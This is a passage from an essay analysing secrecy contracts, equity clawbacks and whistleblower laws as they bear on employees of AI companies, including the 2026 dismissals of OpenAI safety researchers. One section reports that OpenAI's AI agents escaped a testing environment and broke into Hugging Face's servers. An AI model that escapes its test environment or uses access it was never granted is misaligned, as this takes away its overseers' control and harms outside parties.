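Nearly everyone's writing earns less than their equity is worth, so the clawback is usually the heavier penalty. For the book, it is twenty times as large. The difference matters most for the essay, because a constructive trust barely deters people who warn the public, as they usually do, through articles, interviews and posts that pay little or nothing. Snepp could not publish even unpaid essays about the CIA without review, because the injunction covered them and he could have been punished for contempt of court. If the same person published the book and then the essay, the clawback would take all $2 million of equity after the book, so the essay would carry no further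 penalty.

The Supreme Court majority defended the constructive trust by saying that it could not take more from an author than the breach had brought in. A clawback cannot be defended that way, because it takes wages for work done honestly and well. The closest equivalent for a government employee is a statute Stevens mentioned in a footnote, under which people lose their federal pensions if they are convicted of certain crimes involving the disclosure of secrets, whereas OpenAI's papers allowed a clawback if an employee merely refused to sign.

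### What private employers can take from *Snepp*

The majority's ninth footnote would make it hard for a company to obtain the remedy the government won against Snepp if it sued a critical former employee. If CIA contracts fall outside private law because of the director's statutory duty, private law still governs the contracts of a company that has no such duty. The majority's evidence of harm would also be hard to apply to a company, because it concerned nervous foreign sources.

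The eleventh footnote is more useful to employers. In it, the majority remarked that an employee's ordinary duty of confidence was "considerably more expansive" than Stevens supposed and could cover more than classified material. A company might quote this against an author who filled a book with internal but harmless details. But it was only a passing remark, because the majority rested its decision on the written agreement. The remark also would not help against criticism drawn from public facts. An AI company would have a better chance if it copied the 1968 agreement, including its "position of trust" language and its duty to submit manuscripts, and had staff sign on their first day. Even then, a court would probably ask whether a private business needed such a broad promise.

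Stevens's rule of reason, which considers a restriction's necessity, its duration and the public interest, is much more favorable to employees. OpenAI's ban had no end date, and it was hard to call necessary because a separate promise already protected the company's secrets. The public also has an interest in hearing from people who have seen how a powerful technology is built. Stevens quoted a 1916 English decision, *Herbert Morris v. Saxelby*, under which an employer may protect its trade secrets but may not stop a former employee from using skill and knowledge gained on the job. A researcher's trained judgment that a company is careless arguably counts as part of that skill.

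This argument has limits, because Stevens was writing in dissent and discussing promises not to compete, which keep people out of work. Courts enforce non-disparagement agreements, particularly when someone has accepted money to settle a dispute. The rule of reason gives a former employee a good argument against a lifelong ban on criticism obtained by threatening to withhold the employee's own pay, but it does not make every non-disparagement promise void.

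Private employers can still get a constructive trust when an employee profits from confidential information, a use of the remedy that Stevens accepted. He cited several cases, including *Tlapek v. Chevron Oil Co.* (1969), in which a geologist left Chevron and used its confidential findings to acquire oil leases. The rule applies even if the former employee does not compete with the company. An engineer who described an AI company's unpublished training methods in a paid newsletter could therefore lose the subscription income, because it would come from the company's secrets. Stevens found no such link between Snepp's profits and confidential information.

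### Wigand and Wynn-Williams

Snepp believes his case did help private companies. In a 2013 article for CNN, he called the decision a "ticking time-bomb" that went off when the tobacco company Brown & Williamson used it to keep an interview with Jeffrey Wigand off the air. Wigand, the company's former head of research, had signed a confidentiality agreement. In 1995 he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* what he knew about the company's conduct. CBS held the interview back and broadcast the full version only in February 1996, after the Wall Street Journal published Wigand's testimony from a lawsuit.

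The connection with *Snepp* is loose. CBS's lawyers feared a claim for tortious interference, or wrongly causing someone to break a contract. That kind of claim is much older than Snepp's case, and it would have been made against the broadcaster, whereas the government did not sue Snepp's publisher. The decision may have made secrecy contracts look more formidable to nervous lawyers, but CBS had reason to fear a claim from Brown & Williamson without it.

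The dispute between Meta, the owner of Facebook, and Sarah Wynn-Williams is closer to OpenAI's exit agreements. Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025. Meta invoked the non-disparagement promise in her 2017 severance agreement. The agreement sent disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and within days an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and making disparaging remarks until a full hearing. The arbitrator had no power over her publisher, which kept selling the book, and it became a bestseller.

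Meta used its contract with Wynn-Williams to obtain an order restricting her while her book was new. The government had not sought such an order when *Decent Interval* was new. Meta did not need to rely on a fiduciary duty or on *Snepp*. Its position was also stronger than OpenAI's, because a severance agreement normally gives the employee something new in return for signing. In September 2025 the British MP Louise Haigh told the House of Commons that Wynn-Williams faced a fine of $50,000 for each breach. At that rate, forty critical remarks would cost her $2 million, as much as the whole clawback in the example above, even if she earned nothing from them.

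## Whistleblower protection as an exception to secrecy contracts

Suppose an engineer at an AI company has signed a broad nondisclosure agreement. She learns that a model her employer is about to release could help someone attack a power grid, and she tells a federal agency. If a statute makes her agreement void for such reports, the company cannot successfully sue her for breaking it, but it may still fire her. A ban on retaliation lets her sue to recover her job or lost pay, but only after she has lost them. A law can also penalise the company for putting the nondisclosure clause in her contract, so that a regulator can act even if she never reports anything.

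Penalties for the clause itself matter because an agreement can silence people without reaching a court. Judges sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against genuine whistleblowers, but an employee cannot know in advance how a judge will rule, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites a March report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The report found that even unenforceable sweeping agreements discourage employees from reporting, because employees do not know that the agreements cannot be enforced.

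### Telling a regulator and telling the world

Most of these protections depend on who receives the report. LawAI considers section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code the most important existing law for staff at the leading AI companies, most of which have their headquarters in the state. It protects employees who report a violation of law to a government agency or within the company. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, if they do so only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Neither statute gives an employee a general right to take the same information to a newspaper.

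Snepp complained to the CIA's inspector general, got no inquiry, and then published a book. A law modelled on these statutes might have protected his complaint, but it would have left his secrecy agreement in force against the book. There is a good reason for that limit, since an official can read a secret without exposing it to a rival company or a foreign government. But the employee then depends on the official to act. LawAI wants Congress to set up a hotline or an office for "receiving, processing, and perhaps responding to" reports about AI. The word "perhaps" makes a response optional, so an employee could report a concern and get no inquiry, as Snepp did.

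### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven signed by name, including Kokotajlo, who had refused OpenAI's exit agreement. Four of the six anonymous signers still worked at OpenAI, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which advises AI company staff. The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks they feared did not involve breaking the law.

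They made four requests of AI companies:

- stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism over risks
- create an anonymous process for reporting concerns
- support a culture of open criticism
- do not retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks

The last request in the letter, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted, went furthest. The signers accepted that employees should first use an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, if that channel was adequate. Until such a channel existed, they wanted employees to be free to go to the public. Snepp had similarly argued that the CIA's failure to hear him released him from his promise. The courts rejected his argument, so a judge probably would not grant employees the freedom that the signers were asking companies to grant voluntarily.

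OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to an anonymous hotline. In October 2024 it published a policy that forbids retaliation and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies, though AIWI doubts that the ban on retaliation is legally binding. Anthropic said in July 2024 that it had been removing non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. By January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, had given Anthropic ten out of ten for stating that its agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google each got seven, while Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers got zero.

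In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, that the company's nondisclosure agreements broke federal whistleblower rules. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids companies to impede people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. Sayidali and colleagues explain that a company violates the rule by imposing a silencing agreement, even if the agreement silences no one. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty.

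Of the existing laws discussed here, this rule comes closest to punishing a company for the contract alone. But it protects only communication with one regulator about one field of law, so it covers a report about a dangerous model only if the danger also involves something like misleading investors. A fine under the rule would not have freed OpenAI's former staff to publish criticism. Five senators wrote to Altman about the complaint and the agreements, but the SEC has not disclosed whether it took any action.

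### California's SB 53

California legislators took up the signers' point about lawful dangers in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. It prohibits developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk, and from making contracts that prevent those reports. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A risk that a model would kill thirty people would not meet this definition, nor would slow harm to thousands of children in separate incidents. SB 53 separately protects reports that a developer has violated the act's own rules on safety disclosure.

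California's SB 53 protects employees who report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate the problem. The public is not on that list, so *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by two whistleblower lawyers, overstates the law when it says SB 53 bans agreements that would stop employees from speaking publicly. The article makes a stronger criticism of the law's remedies, which is that SB 53, unlike other Californian whistleblower laws, does not expressly let employees recover compensation for lost income or distress.

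It also covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so an accountant who found a suppressed test result would have to rely on the older law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traced the narrower eligibility to late amendments. The law's future is also uncertain because President Trump signed an order in December 2025 aimed at blocking state regulation of AI.

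### The federal bills

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect employees who report that a company has failed to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of casualties, and the employee needs only a reasonable belief that the danger exists. It also covers reports of violations of federal law and of security lapses that could let someone steal a company's AI technology.

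The wording of the danger test is not new. Federal employees are already protected when they disclose dangers of this kind, and Illinois extends that protection to employees in every industry. The word "specific" narrows the test, however. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, expect that reports of highly speculative future harms would probably not qualify. Many warnings about advanced AI concern systems that nobody has built yet, so the requirement could exclude some of the people the bill's supporters want to protect.

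Under another clause, the rights in the bill "may not be waived or altered by any contract". If the bill had been law in 2024, someone who had signed OpenAI's exit agreement could have reported a qualifying danger to a federal agency, and the company could not have used the agreement to defend punishing them. The bill would also override agreements that send such disputes to private arbitration, as Wynn-Williams's severance agreement did. A dismissed employee could win reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees. But as Bullock and Arnold note, the bill would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups, so it would give a critical memoir no new protection.

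Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as essential to pass. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions. In late August Sayidali and colleagues still described all three as proposals, and thought the defence bill gave the protections their best chance of a vote. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Those votes do not settle whether the final text will include the amendment.

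### What critics want added, and what companies stand to lose

Sayidali and colleagues support the federal bills but find three gaps in them. Koch, a co-author, runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, so they write as advocates. Their points, however, come from the texts of the bills.

They first object that the bills help only people who have already spoken. A researcher still deciding whether to call an agency has to weigh the cost of a lawsuit she might eventually win. They want Congress to copy Rule 21F-17 and make imposing the agreement an offence. This would help, but they also report that companies keep writing unenforceable agreements despite the SEC's rule, because the agreements still deter people from speaking.

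The bills also leave out people whom the company does not pay. Outside researchers do much of the work of finding dangerous behaviour in AI models, often through accounts that the company can close if it dislikes a finding. Protection for these researchers would be hard to draft, because companies need to be able to close accounts that are being misused, and a hostile user could claim to be a tester.

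The bills do not specifically mention equity, which is their omission most relevant to OpenAI's exit agreements. They forbid retaliation in general terms, and it is unclear whether a court would decide that this includes cancelling vested equity or keeping someone out of a share sale. A court might also find the loss too speculative to compensate when the company is private and its shares have no market price. A sentence naming equity clawbacks as retaliation would remove the first doubt. As written, the bills do not clearly cover what happened to Kokotajlo, even though his case partly prompted them.

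The arguments for keeping the protections narrow concern trade secrets and security. LawAI argues that if a law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a company could obtain a competitor's model by hiring one employee who had access to it. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. This security argument is similar to the CIA's, and it is a serious reason to restrict disclosure of technical details, but not criticism that reveals none.

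### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. By 1 October OpenAI had dismissed both of them, along with Jasmine Wang, who managed safety programmes.

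OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. It told Forlini that there was a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It told NPR that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes an internal memo, shared by the company, that stated, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns".

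The three researchers gave different accounts of what they had been told. Korbak said that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. Wang said she was told the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. According to the three researchers' joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, she had received access to the recruiting inbox and had asked the IT department to remove it, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

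Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models "monitorable", meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning closely enough to notice problems. The letter states that he checked in with his managers throughout and "took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". All three denied being the source of a leak to the technology publication The Information.

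An outsider cannot tell who is right. OpenAI's account is hard to test because the company refused to give examples, and METR declined to comment. The researchers had an obvious interest in describing their conduct favourably. Wang's explanation concerns email access rather than contact with safety groups, so it is harder to attribute all three dismissals to one motive. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

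The *Snepp* majority thought a former agent should not decide alone which details were harmless, and Balesni's redactions raise the same problem. OpenAI could argue that a researcher who removes what looks sensitive to him may leave in something that a competitor would recognise. But if the letter is accurate, Balesni was in discussion with board members and executives, whereas Snepp hid his manuscript from the CIA. A written rule also required Snepp to submit everything, while the researchers say that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation.

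The cases are otherwise different. OpenAI dismissed current employees over how they handled information at work. They had not published a book, and the news reports don't mention a court ruling or seizure of profits. An employer can usually dismiss someone it no longer trusts without proving a breach of contract, so OpenAI did not need a ruling like *Snepp* to dismiss them.

### Which laws would have covered the three researchers

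Section 1102.5 would help only if one of them had reported a suspected violation of law to a government agency or inside the company. On an ordinary reading, talking to METR does not count as either kind of report. Korbak's lawyers might reply that OpenAI had made METR part of its own investigation, so a report to METR was in effect internal. That argument is untested, and it would not cover Balesni's contacts with other companies. Rule 21F-17 is less relevant, because nobody has said that the dispute involved reports to the SEC.

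SB 53 fits somewhat better. Korbak and Balesni worked on safety risks, so they probably count as covered employees, and a warning that developers were losing the ability to monitor their models might meet the catastrophic threshold. If either man gave such a warning to a manager with the power to act on it, and OpenAI dismissed him for it, he would have a claim. Under California law, he would have to show only that the warning contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. To meet that burden, the company would have to produce the specifics it has so far withheld, though a judge might keep them confidential.

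The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would make the danger easier to establish, because "substantial and specific" is easier to prove than fifty casualties. It would still not protect reports to METR, because it does not cover reports to watchdog groups. Wang has the weakest claim under any of these laws if the email was the real reason. She would need evidence that it was a pretext and that she had made a protected report. A simpler case is already in a California state court. A former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, claims that xAI fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about its chatbot, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

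The 2024 open letter described the researchers' situation more closely than any of the statutes or bills. Its signers asked for a channel to "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise", a description that fits METR, but the letter did not bind any company.
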